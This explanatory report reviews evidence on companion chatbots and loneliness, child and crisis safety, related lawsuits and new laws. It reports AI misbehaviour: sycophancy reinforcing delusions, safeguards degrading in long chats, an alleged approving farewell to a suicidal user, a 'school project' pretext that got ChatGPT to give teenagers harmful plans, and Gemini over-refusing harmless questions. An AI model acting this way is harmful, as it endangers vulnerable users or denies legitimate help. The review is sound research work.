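The app may have had no effect. If 200 people were lonely to begin with, and 40% of them downloaded the app compared with 10% of everyone else, the survey would give these numbers. It would also give them if people downloaded the app regardless of how lonely they were, and the app then made some of them lonely. In that case, only about 23 of the 160 users would have been lonely at the start, and the app would have made another 57 lonely.

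A survey taken before anyone downloaded the app could separate the two explanations. Eighty of the future users would already be lonely if the app has no effect, but only 23 if it causes loneliness. Researchers who question the same people repeatedly can make this comparison, though something that affects both chatbot use and loneliness can still mislead them. For example, a divorce might lead someone to download the app in March and to lose half their friends by June. They would become lonelier after downloading the app, but because of the divorce.

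Random assignment deals with this problem. If a coin toss decides who uses the chatbot, recently divorced people, like any other kind of person, will be split roughly equally between the two groups. Any later difference between the groups that is too large to be chance must then come from the assignment. But participants do what the researchers ask instead of what they would have chosen. Researchers also can't assign someone to fall in love with a character, and trials tend to last only weeks.

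### Relief after a conversation

The best evidence that chatbots help people is about how they feel just after a chat. Julian De Freitas and his colleagues report in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) that talking to a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. It also relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or using a task-based assistant, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026).

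Knowledge at Wharton describes an experiment in which people had 15-minute conversations with chatbots. A deliberately useless chatbot had no effect on loneliness, a helpful but unempathetic one reduced it slightly, and a helpful, friendly and upbeat one reduced it most.

In another experiment, people talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week. The 2024 draft of *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* reports that loneliness fell after every session and was significantly lower than in a control group on four of the seven days. In a To Vima article about tests with about 1,100 people, De Freitas gives the average drop as 16 points on a 100-point scale, which is large and more than participants had expected. However, the analysis included only people who completed all seven days, and those who disliked the chats were probably more likely to drop out. The researchers also measured loneliness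 right after each chat, so the experiment shows relief that people can get again the next day, but not a lasting change in their social lives.

Temporary relief is still valuable, for example to someone who can't sleep at three in the morning and may have nobody else to talk to.

In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (2026), Li, Folk and colleagues tested whether the relief from talking to a chatbot builds up over time. For two weeks, 296 first-semester university students either talked to a supportive chatbot called Sam, texted a randomly chosen fellow student, or wrote a short journal entry. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), Sam eased students' negative mood, but only those who texted another student became less lonely. This was despite Sam's messages expressing more empathy than the human partners' messages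 did. Li attributes the result to people also needing a chance to give something back.

The comparison slightly favoured the human partners, since the paired students had met briefly in person and Sam may not have remembered earlier chats. Still, a fellow student has a real advantage over a chatbot because they can become a friend and introduce someone to other people.

There is more research on symptoms of depression and anxiety. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) cites an analysis of 32 randomised trials that found significant short-term improvements in both. The analysis found no significant long-term effects, but most of the trials followed people for eight weeks or less, so long-term benefits remain largely untested. A second analysis also found reduced symptoms, but no significant improvement in overall well-being.

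The wellness app Flourish, whose chatbot used no manipulative farewells, produced small social benefits in a randomised trial with students. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports that students who had the app did better on loneliness and belonging, with standardised effects of 0.03 and 0.04. The analysis included everyone who received the app, even those who hardly used it, so regular users may have gained more. In a New York pilot programme, nearly 1,000 older adults also reported less loneliness after using a chatbot. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) mentions no comparison group for that programme, so some of the improvement may have had other causes.

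### A month of conversations

In the four-week trial of 981 people by MIT and OpenAI, researchers assigned conversation topics and randomly varied whether participants talked to ChatGPT by text, in a neutral voice or in an expressive one. Personal topics shifted people's stated preferences towards AI, but *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports that none of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

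Participants who chose to use the chatbot more did consistently worse, whichever experimental condition they were in. The researchers did not assign how much people used it, so those who were already lonely or becoming dependent may simply have talked for longer. Every group also used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether using it at all helped or harmed people.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied the chatbot's personality instead. The team, which included researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute, asked 2,028 British adults to talk to a version of Llama 3.1 for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They controlled its warmth with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal calculations. At a strength of +1, the chatbot joked, expressed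 feelings and tried to build a relationship. At −1 it was cold and formal, and at 0 it behaved as usual.

In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. But people felt an average of 6 points sadder when conversations with a warm version ended, and this difference grew over the month. Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" the chatbot more while "liking" it less, a combination that also occurs in addiction. Attachment was highest at a strength of about +0.5. The typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to that level, at +0.28 on the same scale.

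The extra attachment brought no measurable benefit to emotional or social health. The warm and cold versions differed by 0.00 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores are spread) in their effect on emotional health. The margin of error was 0.05, which rules out all but very small differences. The trial also found no significant difference in social health, which combined loneliness and social connection. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. A comparison with 1,506 people in a separate study, who had talked to the AI only once, suggests that the political conversations helped rather than that the emotional ones did harm. This evidence is weaker because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies.

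About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more over the month while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues call a signal of dependency. They estimate that roughly 250 of every 1,000 people who talk to a warm version show this pattern, compared with 207 of every 1,000 who talk to a cold one, or one more person for every 23. When the conversations were also emotional, there was one more case for every 11 people. The pattern is based on ratings of sadness and enjoyment, so many of these people may not be emotionally dependent.

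In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) randomly assigned 12,365 French adults to two groups. They asked half to have at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with an AI tool of their choice. The rest carried on as usual, a control group that the two trials above lacked. Compared with the control group, the AI group became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood, and ate more dinners alone. According to Osmonbekov, they also spent less time with friends and family, although they found the conversations pleasant.

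This trial is the strongest evidence that personal conversations with chatbots can make people lonelier, because it was large and randomised and used real products. The abstract reports no effect sizes. In their plan for the trial, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), the researchers aimed for enough participants to detect a difference of about 0.06 standard deviations, so a statistically significant effect could still be very small.

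The control group had no daily task, so the trial does not establish that the AI itself did more harm than the daily focus on personal matters. People who write about their worries in a diary for 28 days might also become gloomier. The researchers had listed such rumination as a possible mechanism before the trial began, and Fréget told Osmonbekov that AI conversations might prolong it or reinforce grievances. The trial still supports advice against daily personal conversations with a chatbot as a remedy for loneliness.

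One possible cause is sycophancy. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, studied 1,364 American adults over three weeks. In three of the four groups, each person had 12 conversations about personal problems with a version of GPT-4o that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them. The fourth group had no conversations. People with the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with their real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral version.

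Participants did not spend less time with other people, and their mood was no different. But they became nearly as willing to seek personal advice from the chatbot as from close friends and family. The researchers chose situations in which uncritical support could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, so the effect may be smaller in everyday conversations.

In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. This suggests a stronger preference for flattery than Conlon and Schwardmann found. However, Ibrahim and colleagues had removed affirming language from the neutral version, so it was probably colder than an ordinary chatbot.

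### Two weeks without AI

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to avoid AI assistants for two weeks and 319 to avoid them for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

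Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group. These participants also reported more in-person contact and social support, but their mood and general well-being did not improve significantly.

If loneliness follows a bell curve, an effect of 0.10 standard deviations means that someone who was lonelier than 50 out of 100 people would be lonelier than about 46 of them after avoiding AI for two weeks. Few people would notice such a change in themselves, though it could matter across millions of users if it lasted.

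The estimate is also uncertain. Dolan (2026), in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*, points out that the researchers had planned the study to detect effects of at least 0.30 standard deviations. When effects are smaller than a study was designed to detect, the estimates that reach significance tend to be too large. Participants also knew whether they had given up AI for one day or two weeks, which may have influenced their answers. In the one-day group, 26% did not finish the study, compared with 14% in the two-week group. Zhao and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for this, but no adjustment can fully replace the missing answers.

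The result is surprising mainly because these people used AI mostly for practical tasks. Relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2% of their past conversations. When Zhao and colleagues asked the two-week group how their social lives had changed, 7.7% of the answers mentioned turning to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as asking a relative for a recipe. Another 9.2% mentioned more free time or fewer distractions from devices. A break from another absorbing app might have had some of the same effect. About 42% of the answers described little or no social change.

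Two weeks after participants could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. The two-week group said they were still using AI less, but use recorded by ChatGPT did not differ significantly between the groups. The lasting effect might therefore come from renewed habits with other people, or from differences in who answered the last survey.

### A year of companionship

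Evidence about longer periods comes from people who chose how much to use chatbots. Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, they report that people whose social use of chatbots increased later became lonelier, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use had no significant effect on later connection.

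Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, describes a possible vicious circle in which loneliness leads people to chatbots and chatbot use makes them lonelier. This is plausible, but the evidence for each half comes from a different measure. One is a single question, which can reflect a bad week, and the other is a broad, stable measure, which may miss a gradual change. The study makes it hard to attribute the correlation between chatbot use and loneliness entirely to chatbots or entirely to lonely people seeking them out.

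In a paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Yutong Zhang and colleagues at Stanford reported that confiding in AI companions was linked to lower well-being, based on survey data from 1,131 Character.ai users. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, adds that 244 of these users donated 4,363 chat sessions. Stanford University (2026) summarises the paper as showing that opening up to chatbots made some people feel worse, but a single survey cannot establish that confiding caused the lower well-being.

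The team's follow-up, *Living with AI Companions* (2026), surveyed 1,182 Character.ai users and questioned 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had kept up intense use, companionship and self-disclosure had lower well-being, mainly because they had less in-person contact. Time with a character may have replaced time with friends, or people may have lost touch with friends for another reason and kept the character for company. Also, 63% of the original participants did not take the second survey. If people who had recovered and left the app were less likely to answer, the results would make long-term use look worse than it is.

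### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent disagreement between the experiments comes from what each one compared with the chatbot.

| Comparison | Period | Result for chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Watching YouTube or writing a journal | One session | Less lonely |
| Talking to a stranger | One session | About equally lonely |
| Texting a fellow student | Two weeks | Less improvement in loneliness |
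| The same chatbot with a colder manner | Four weeks | More attached, no healthier |
| Carrying on as usual | Four weeks | Lonelier |
| Avoiding AI assistants | Two weeks | Slightly lonelier |

A chatbot's measured effect depends on what it is compared with and over what period. It can do better than YouTube over one evening but worse than a classmate over two weeks. Suppose a daily chat lifts someone's mood for an hour but also makes them a little less likely to phone a friend. A questionnaire right after the chat will show the better mood, while one at the end of the month is more likely to show the effect of less contact with friends. The French trial fits this account, because people enjoyed the conversations but still became lonelier.

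A warm manner also seems to have different effects in the short and long term. In De Freitas's research it made a 15-minute chat better at relieving loneliness, but in Kirk's four-week trial it increased attachment without improving health. An operator that tests its chatbot only in short sessions would therefore probably choose the warmer version and miss the disadvantage.

It is less clear which users benefit. A chatbot may displace less human contact for someone who is housebound than for someone with a busy social life. But in Zhang's survey, the link between confiding and low well-being was strongest among the most isolated users, who may have been unhappy already. Ibrahim and colleagues could rule out that explanation, and they found that the effects of sycophancy did not depend on the strength of people's social networks.

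Trials may also miss some of the benefit because participants don't choose whether to use a chatbot. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found that AI support had an advantage only among people who had chosen it. Someone who wants to talk to a chatbot about a miscarriage because telling a relative feels impossible may gain more than a participant who has to find a personal topic every day for 28 days. But people who choose AI support may also differ in other ways, so the advantage may not come from the choice itself.

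The trials give good evidence of short-term relief, and weaker evidence that regular use makes people slightly lonelier over several weeks. Ordinary chatbots seem unlikely to bring the average user large, lasting benefits, but wellness apps and chatbots for treating symptoms have better results and may need to be judged separately.

### Assistants that people use in passing

None of these studies measured the effect of an airline's help window, a retailer's shopping assistant or the Meta AI button in WhatsApp. The study by Zhao and colleagues comes closest because its participants mostly asked practical questions. But they used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, and the researchers blocked all the main assistants. Someone who asks a shop's chatbot about a parcel twice a year would lose far less if that chatbot were blocked.

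Embedded assistants may also replace a different kind of contact, since a customer who uses a support bot usually misses a conversation with an employee rather than a friend. Losing that conversation could still do slight harm, because Zhao and colleagues cite research in which even brief exchanges with strangers improved people's mood and sense of belonging. An assistant in a messaging app might have a larger effect if people ask it for a restaurant or a recipe instead of asking the friends they message there. But it might also increase contact with friends, for example by helping someone plan a dinner with them.

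Results for research chatbots may not apply to commercial apps with features meant to bring people back. The chatbot in Ibrahim's trial kept no memory of earlier conversations. Kirk and colleagues tested memory and found that it had little effect on the chatbot's appeal, but they studied a month of scheduled conversations, not years with a character that messages users first or pleads with them to stay.

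Average results can also hide rare but serious harm. If 0.15% of people develop the kind of attachment that OpenAI monitors for among ChatGPT users, a trial with 2,000 participants would include about three of them. Even if a chatbot doubled that number, the trial would probably not detect the increase.

Operators are in the best position to fill these gaps. Meta could hide its assistant from a random 1% of WhatsApp users for three months and ask both them and a similar group who still had it how lonely they felt and how often they saw friends. Chai could have added the same questions to its thirty-day experiments on retention.

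## Children and people in crisis

Rare but serious harm from chatbots probably falls more heavily on children and people in crisis. A chatbot's question that keeps a healthy adult up for ten more minutes could keep a suicidal 16-year-old talking to the chatbot instead of a parent.

### Why the same chatbot is riskier for some people

Teenagers have less experience to check a chatbot's advice against, and they tend to be more sensitive to approval than adults are. Their parents may not know to watch for trouble. McClain and colleagues found that 64% of American teenagers used chatbots, but only about half of parents said their teenager did.

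Isolated people lack a second opinion. If a man suspects his colleagues of plotting against him, a friend might tell him that it sounds unlikely. But a man who sees nobody may discuss his suspicion only with a chatbot, which will tend to give him more reasons for it than against it.

Ordinary conversational habits can be dangerous for people with a mental illness. Most people enjoy a chatbot's interest in their plans, but it can seriously harm someone who is becoming manic. In August 2025 OpenAI gave the example of a user who has not slept for two nights, feels invincible and says they can drive around the clock. The company acknowledged that ChatGPT might not recognise the danger and could "subtly reinforce" the belief by asking curious questions.

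The risk also grows with the length of a conversation. OpenAI admitted in the same statement that its safeguards were less reliable in long exchanges because parts of the model's safety training "may degrade". ChatGPT might suggest a helpline when a user first mentioned suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that broke OpenAI's rules. OpenAI didn't explain the cause in detail. It probably happens because the model predicts each reply from all the text before it, so after hundreds of intimate, agreeable messages it tends to keep agreeing in the same intimate tone.

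Long conversations would be riskier even if the safeguards stayed equally reliable throughout. Suppose each reply to a suicidal user had an independent 1% chance of being unsafe. A conversation with 10 replies would have about a 10% chance of containing at least one unsafe reply. With 200 replies, the chance would be about 87%.

### How many teenagers confide in chatbots

In a Pew survey, 12% of American teenagers said they had used chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 16% said they had used them for casual conversation. Those shares represent roughly 2.5 million and about 3.4 million people. Because Pew asked whether teenagers had ever done these things, the figures don't distinguish those who tried it once from those who do it every night.

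The survey's margin of error is 3.3 percentage points, so the small gap between teenagers and adults overall could be due to chance. Pew recruited the teenagers through their parents, and some may not have disclosed private conversations.

In 2025, Common Sense Media, an American children's advocacy group, surveyed 1,060 teenagers and found that a much higher share, 72%, had tried an AI companion at least once. That figure covers any use, not just use for comfort, and only a third of the teenagers said they used companions for social interaction or relationships.

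### Two deaths

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. According to Dawn, she alleged that he had become emotionally dependent on a Character.ai chatbot inspired by *Game of Thrones*. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. Tech Justice Law, which helped to represent Garcia, called Conway's refusal to dismiss the founders from the case especially notable. But the ruling did not establish what the chatbot had done to Setzer, because at that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim.

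In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle with Garcia and the plaintiffs in four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to ABC17 News. They did not disclose the terms. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the dispute, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Companies settle to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial as well as the risk of losing, so the settlement is weak evidence about the cause of Setzer's death.

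Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. In August, his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for defective design, failure to warn and negligence, among other claims (*Raine v. OpenAI Complaint*). They allege that Adam started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and that over several months it became his "closest confidant" (Fortune, 2025).

Adam's family counted 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT, according to a second Fortune report (2025). OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm but never ended the conversation. The family also alleges that OpenAI already had technology to cut off users who asked for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

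OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its November 2025 answer, described by Insurance Journal (2025), the company said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot about recurring suicidal thoughts from several years before he first used it. OpenAI also argued that he had broken its terms of use. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, objected that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", according to PC Gamer.

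Both sides' counts can be right. A reply that recommends a helpline probably mentions suicide, so some of the 1,275 mentions may come from the more than 100 attempts to get Adam help. A chatbot can also recommend a helpline a hundred times and still give a dangerous answer another time. To judge the case, a jury would need to read the conversations in order, but OpenAI filed the full transcripts under seal. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts make it harder to tell what ChatGPT contributed, but the safeguards are supposed to protect people with such thoughts.

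OpenAI made its admission about long conversations on the day the Raines sued. The admission is important evidence because it concerns the weakness they allege, but OpenAI was describing its product in general and did not concede that the safeguards had failed Adam.

### The later lawsuits

In November 2025, lawyers filed seven more suits against OpenAI on behalf of six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative, according to another Fortune report (2025). The family of Zane Shamblin, one of the four who died, alleges that ChatGPT replied with an approving farewell when he indicated at about 4 a.m. that it was time to end his life (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, 2026).

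In their petition to the California courts, the plaintiffs' lawyers in these suits blame a memory that stored intimate details, human-like mannerisms, sycophancy, constant availability and a tendency to prolong conversations. Experiments have found some support for parts of this list. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, for example, a warmer chatbot increased users' attachment. But evidence that a feature increases attachment on average does not show that it caused a particular death.

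In San Francisco Superior Court's *Order re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy combined 12 cases, including Raine, into one proceeding on 3 February, despite opposition from Adam's father. Murphy also halted the cases until a new judge could take charge. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that the new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers in August. None of these rulings decides whether ChatGPT was defective or caused anyone's death.

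In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a separate federal case over a man who killed his mother and then himself (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).

More suits followed in 2026. In June a Canadian mother sued OpenAI over her daughter's suicide (The Straits Times, *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, 2026). In July a man with bipolar disorder alleged that ChatGPT had driven him deeper into his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360, *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). Showing that a chatbot made an existing illness worse requires different evidence from showing that it made a healthy person ill.

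The family of Mathias Habib, who died at 15, alleges that three months of philosophical conversations with ChatGPT convinced him that life was suffering. Tech Justice Law (2026), one of the organisations that sued on the family's behalf in October, describes him as healthy, with no history of mental health problems. According to the lawyers, police found no family or emotional cause for his death. That makes other explanations less likely, but suicide can follow distress that nobody noticed, and OpenAI has yet to test the account in court.

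Eight states also sued OpenAI on 14 October, after Florida did so in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims, especially to parents, about the safety of a harmful product. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent or adequate age checks. The states' case may be easier to prove than the families', because a misleading safety claim can break consumer law even if nobody can prove what caused a particular death.

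Lawsuits can't show how common such deaths are. Lawyers choose cases with troubling transcripts, and people whom a chatbot has helped have no reason to sue.

### More than a million users a week

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT in a given week, or about 1.2 million, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It estimated that 0.07%, or about 560,000, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some users were in both groups, and the estimates depend on the same kind of error-prone classifier as OpenAI's figure for emotional attachment.

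These numbers do not show that ChatGPT caused the crises. Any group of 800 million people includes many who are suicidal. If 1% of adults make a suicide plan in a given year, which is a little below the rate in US government surveys, and each remains in that state for eight weeks, then about 0.15% of adults would be planning suicide in an average week even if chatbots did not exist. The eight weeks is an assumption, so the match with OpenAI's figure is a coincidence, and many suicidal people never tell a chatbot. But the example shows that a figure of this size could arise without chatbots causing any of the crises.

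The estimates also don't rule out harm from ChatGPT, because the 0.15% could include both people it had calmed and people it had made worse. Researchers could begin to tell these groups apart by examining how users' messages changed after good and bad replies.

The figures are more useful as a measure of how much depends on ChatGPT's answers. If ChatGPT responded well to 99% of those 1.2 million people, 12,000 would still get a poor response every week.

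### Tests with invented teenagers and crises

In 2025, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as 13-year-olds and asked ChatGPT about drugs, eating disorders and self-harm. It usually gave warnings. But when the researchers said the information was for a presentation or school project, an excuse any 13-year-old could think of, it went on to produce detailed, personalised plans, as Fortune reported. The group also collected 1,200 answers to 60 such prompts and classed 53% as harmful. The researchers were looking for failures, so this isn't the rate a typical teenager would encounter.

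Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, tested a wider range of questions the same year. Thirteen clinicians rated 30 questions about suicide by how dangerous a direct answer would be, and the team put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. ChatGPT and Claude never directly answered the most dangerous questions. For questions in the next most dangerous category, ChatGPT answered directly 78% of the time, Claude 69% and Gemini 20%. Gemini also often refused harmless questions, such as requests for statistics. The researchers asked each question on its own, so the test could not detect safeguards that weaken as a conversation goes on.

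The companion app Character.ai also did badly in a 2025 test by two advocacy groups, ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative. Adults used the app for 50 hours through accounts registered to children and recorded 669 harmful interactions, or about one every four and a half minutes. The groups decided what counted as harmful, and the adults may have led the characters further than many children would.

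The models in all three tests are now old. OpenAI has published newer results from tests it designed and ran itself. The table shows how often two versions of GPT-5 gave the response OpenAI wanted in sets of more than 1,000 difficult conversations.

| Subject of the conversation | Earlier GPT-5 (%) | GPT-5 of October 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm and suicide | 77 | 91 |
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27 | 92 |
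| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50 | 97 |

OpenAI chose test cases that were hard for its models, so failures should be rarer in ordinary use. But the rise from 27% to 92% may partly reflect training on conversations similar to those in the test. Clinicians who rated replies independently agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. A score of 97% therefore measures compliance with OpenAI's rules, which some clinicians might dispute.

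OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports the most recent results, on danger that becomes clear only gradually. A user might mention despair on Monday and ask an innocent-looking question in a new chat on Thursday. OpenAI now has a separate model write short, temporary notes about such warning signs, which ChatGPT can consult in later chats. On GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model in May 2026, safe responses rose by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases that spanned several chats. In long single conversations, the update raised them by 50%. OpenAI did not give the starting rates, which determine how many failures remain. A 50% increase from a starting rate of 40% would leave 40% of responses unsafe, while the same increase from 60% would leave 10%.

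### Meta's rules on minors

Tests can show that a chatbot behaves badly with children, but they seldom show whether the operator allowed it. In August 2025, Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots could say. The rules allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", but forbade some sexual descriptions of children under 13. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document.

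Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages about romantic conversations with children after Reuters asked about them. A spokesman, Andy Stone, called the passages erroneous and inconsistent with Meta's policies. That is hard to accept as a full explanation, because the document itself set out policy and several departments had approved it. The document does not show how often Meta's chatbots actually talked to children this way.

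Two weeks later Meta announced that it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with teenagers, and to direct them to expert help. It also said that the chatbots would avoid romantic conversations with teenagers and that teenagers would lose access to some AI characters. In October 2025 Meta announced controls that would let parents block their teenagers' private chats with AI characters. In January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters worldwide until a new version was ready. Teenagers could still use the ordinary Meta AI assistant.

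A rule against discussing suicide at all can also do harm. A teenager who has finally described the problem may take an immediate referral as a refusal to listen. A chatbot can reduce this risk by staying supportive while it directs the user to a person, but Meta's announcements don't establish how well its chatbots do this.

### Character.ai closes its chats to minors

On 29 October 2025, Character.ai announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat with its characters by 25 November. Until then, it limited them to two hours of chat a day and gradually reduced that limit. Minors could still use other features, such as making videos and interactive stories. The company also introduced software to estimate users' ages. It said that under-18s made up less than a tenth of its users.

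Little is known about the ban's effects, and no published study has compared teenagers' well-being before and after it. Some teenagers posted tearful goodbyes to their characters, much as adults did when Replika and GPT-4o changed. Others may have given a false age or moved to an app with fewer safeguards. Character.ai still held minors' accounts when it filed for bankruptcy a year later, but these don't show how many of their owners used the app or had got around the ban. Pew's survey of teenagers ended three weeks before the announcement, so it can serve only as a baseline.

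Researchers could have studied the effects of the ban by comparing users who turned 18 just before it, and kept their characters, with slightly younger users who lost them. The two groups were probably alike in most other ways. The study could have compared their loneliness, sleep and use of other apps a few months later. Character.ai had the ages and contact details needed to invite both groups.

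### People who feel helped

In a 2025 survey of 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21, RAND researchers found that 13% had used a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous. Of those users, 93% found the advice at least somewhat helpful. People often rate flattering replies highly, so these ratings don't prove the advice was good. Still, some of these young people may have had no other help they could afford or were willing to seek.

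In a survey of 1,006 adult students who used Replika, published by Stanford researchers in 2024, 30 said the app had halted their suicidal thoughts. The survey had no comparison group, so some of them might have recovered anyway. It also could not include anyone who had died, which biases it toward good outcomes. The lawsuits have the opposite bias because they involve only people who believe a chatbot harmed them or their relatives.

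A randomised trial at Dartmouth gives stronger evidence. It tested Therabot, a chatbot built for treatment, with 210 adults who had depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. After four weeks, depressive symptoms had fallen by an average of 51% among users with depression, a larger drop than in a waiting-list group. Staff monitored the conversations and could step in when someone was in danger, which companion apps rarely offer. The trial supports supervised treatment for adults, but it doesn't show whether unsupervised companion chatbots are safe for teenagers.

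Character.ai's ban would not have prevented most of the help that young people described to RAND, because they can still ask a general assistant for advice. The ban mainly ended continuing relationships with characters, and the evidence that these benefit minors is much weaker. The teenagers most attached to the characters may have found the change hardest, and four weeks' notice gave them little time to find someone else to talk to.

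## Safeguards and laws, and whether they work

Character.ai banned minors from open-ended chat voluntarily and on its own schedule. Lawmakers have since begun to make safeguards compulsory. In 2026, legislators in 34 American states introduced about 100 chatbot bills, and governors had signed 16 of them by the end of July, according to JCOTS. The laws rely on similar measures, few of which have been tested on real users.

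### The main laws

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), known as SB 243, became the model for laws and bills in several other states. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. In *Adam's Law*, the lawyers Eichen and Leong (2026) expect this definition to cover some general-purpose chatbots because it depends on what a chatbot can do, not how the operator markets it. SB 243 exempts bots used only for customer service, video game characters that cannot talk about much besides the game, and simple smart speakers. Many advocacy groups withdrew their support after industry won changes including the video game and smart speaker exemptions.

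California's second law, SB 1119, uses the same definition. It is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. New York's law is narrower, covering only chatbots that are designed to simulate a lasting relationship and that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. The EU's AI Act covers AI systems of every kind. Article 5 bans harmful manipulation, and Article 50 requires disclosure of AI.

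| Law | In force | Who can enforce it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | February 2025 | Authorities can fine companies up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| New York's companion law | November 2025 | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |
| California's SB 243 | January 2026 | Injured people can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
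| EU AI Act, Article 50 | August 2026 | Authorities can fine companies up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| California's Adam's Law | January 2027, with most duties from July 2027 | Certain public prosecutors and harmed children can sue |

American laws protect children much more than adults, partly because a White House executive order of December 2025 discouraged states from passing onerous AI laws but made an exception for child safety. JCOTS reports that several states focused on minors as a result.

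### Telling users they are talking to AI

New York requires operators to tell every user that they are not communicating with a human. Operators must give this notice at the start of a conversation, though they need not do so more than once a day, and repeat it at least every three hours as the conversation continues. SB 243 requires a notice for adults only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled, and Article 50 has a similar exception where the use of AI is obvious. A companion app that labels its characters as AI on every screen may therefore need no further notice for adults in California or Europe.

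Disclosure is most useful to people who don't know what they are talking to, such as a customer in a support chat who thinks an employee is typing. It is less useful against attachment. Some of the people Chen and colleagues interviewed were attached to a chatbot they knew was a program. Others spoke of theirs as conscious, and a notice that it is artificial wouldn't contradict them, because a person can believe that an AI is conscious. Adam's Law addresses that belief more directly by requiring operators, from July 2027, to take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from telling children that they are sentient, conscious or capable of emotion.

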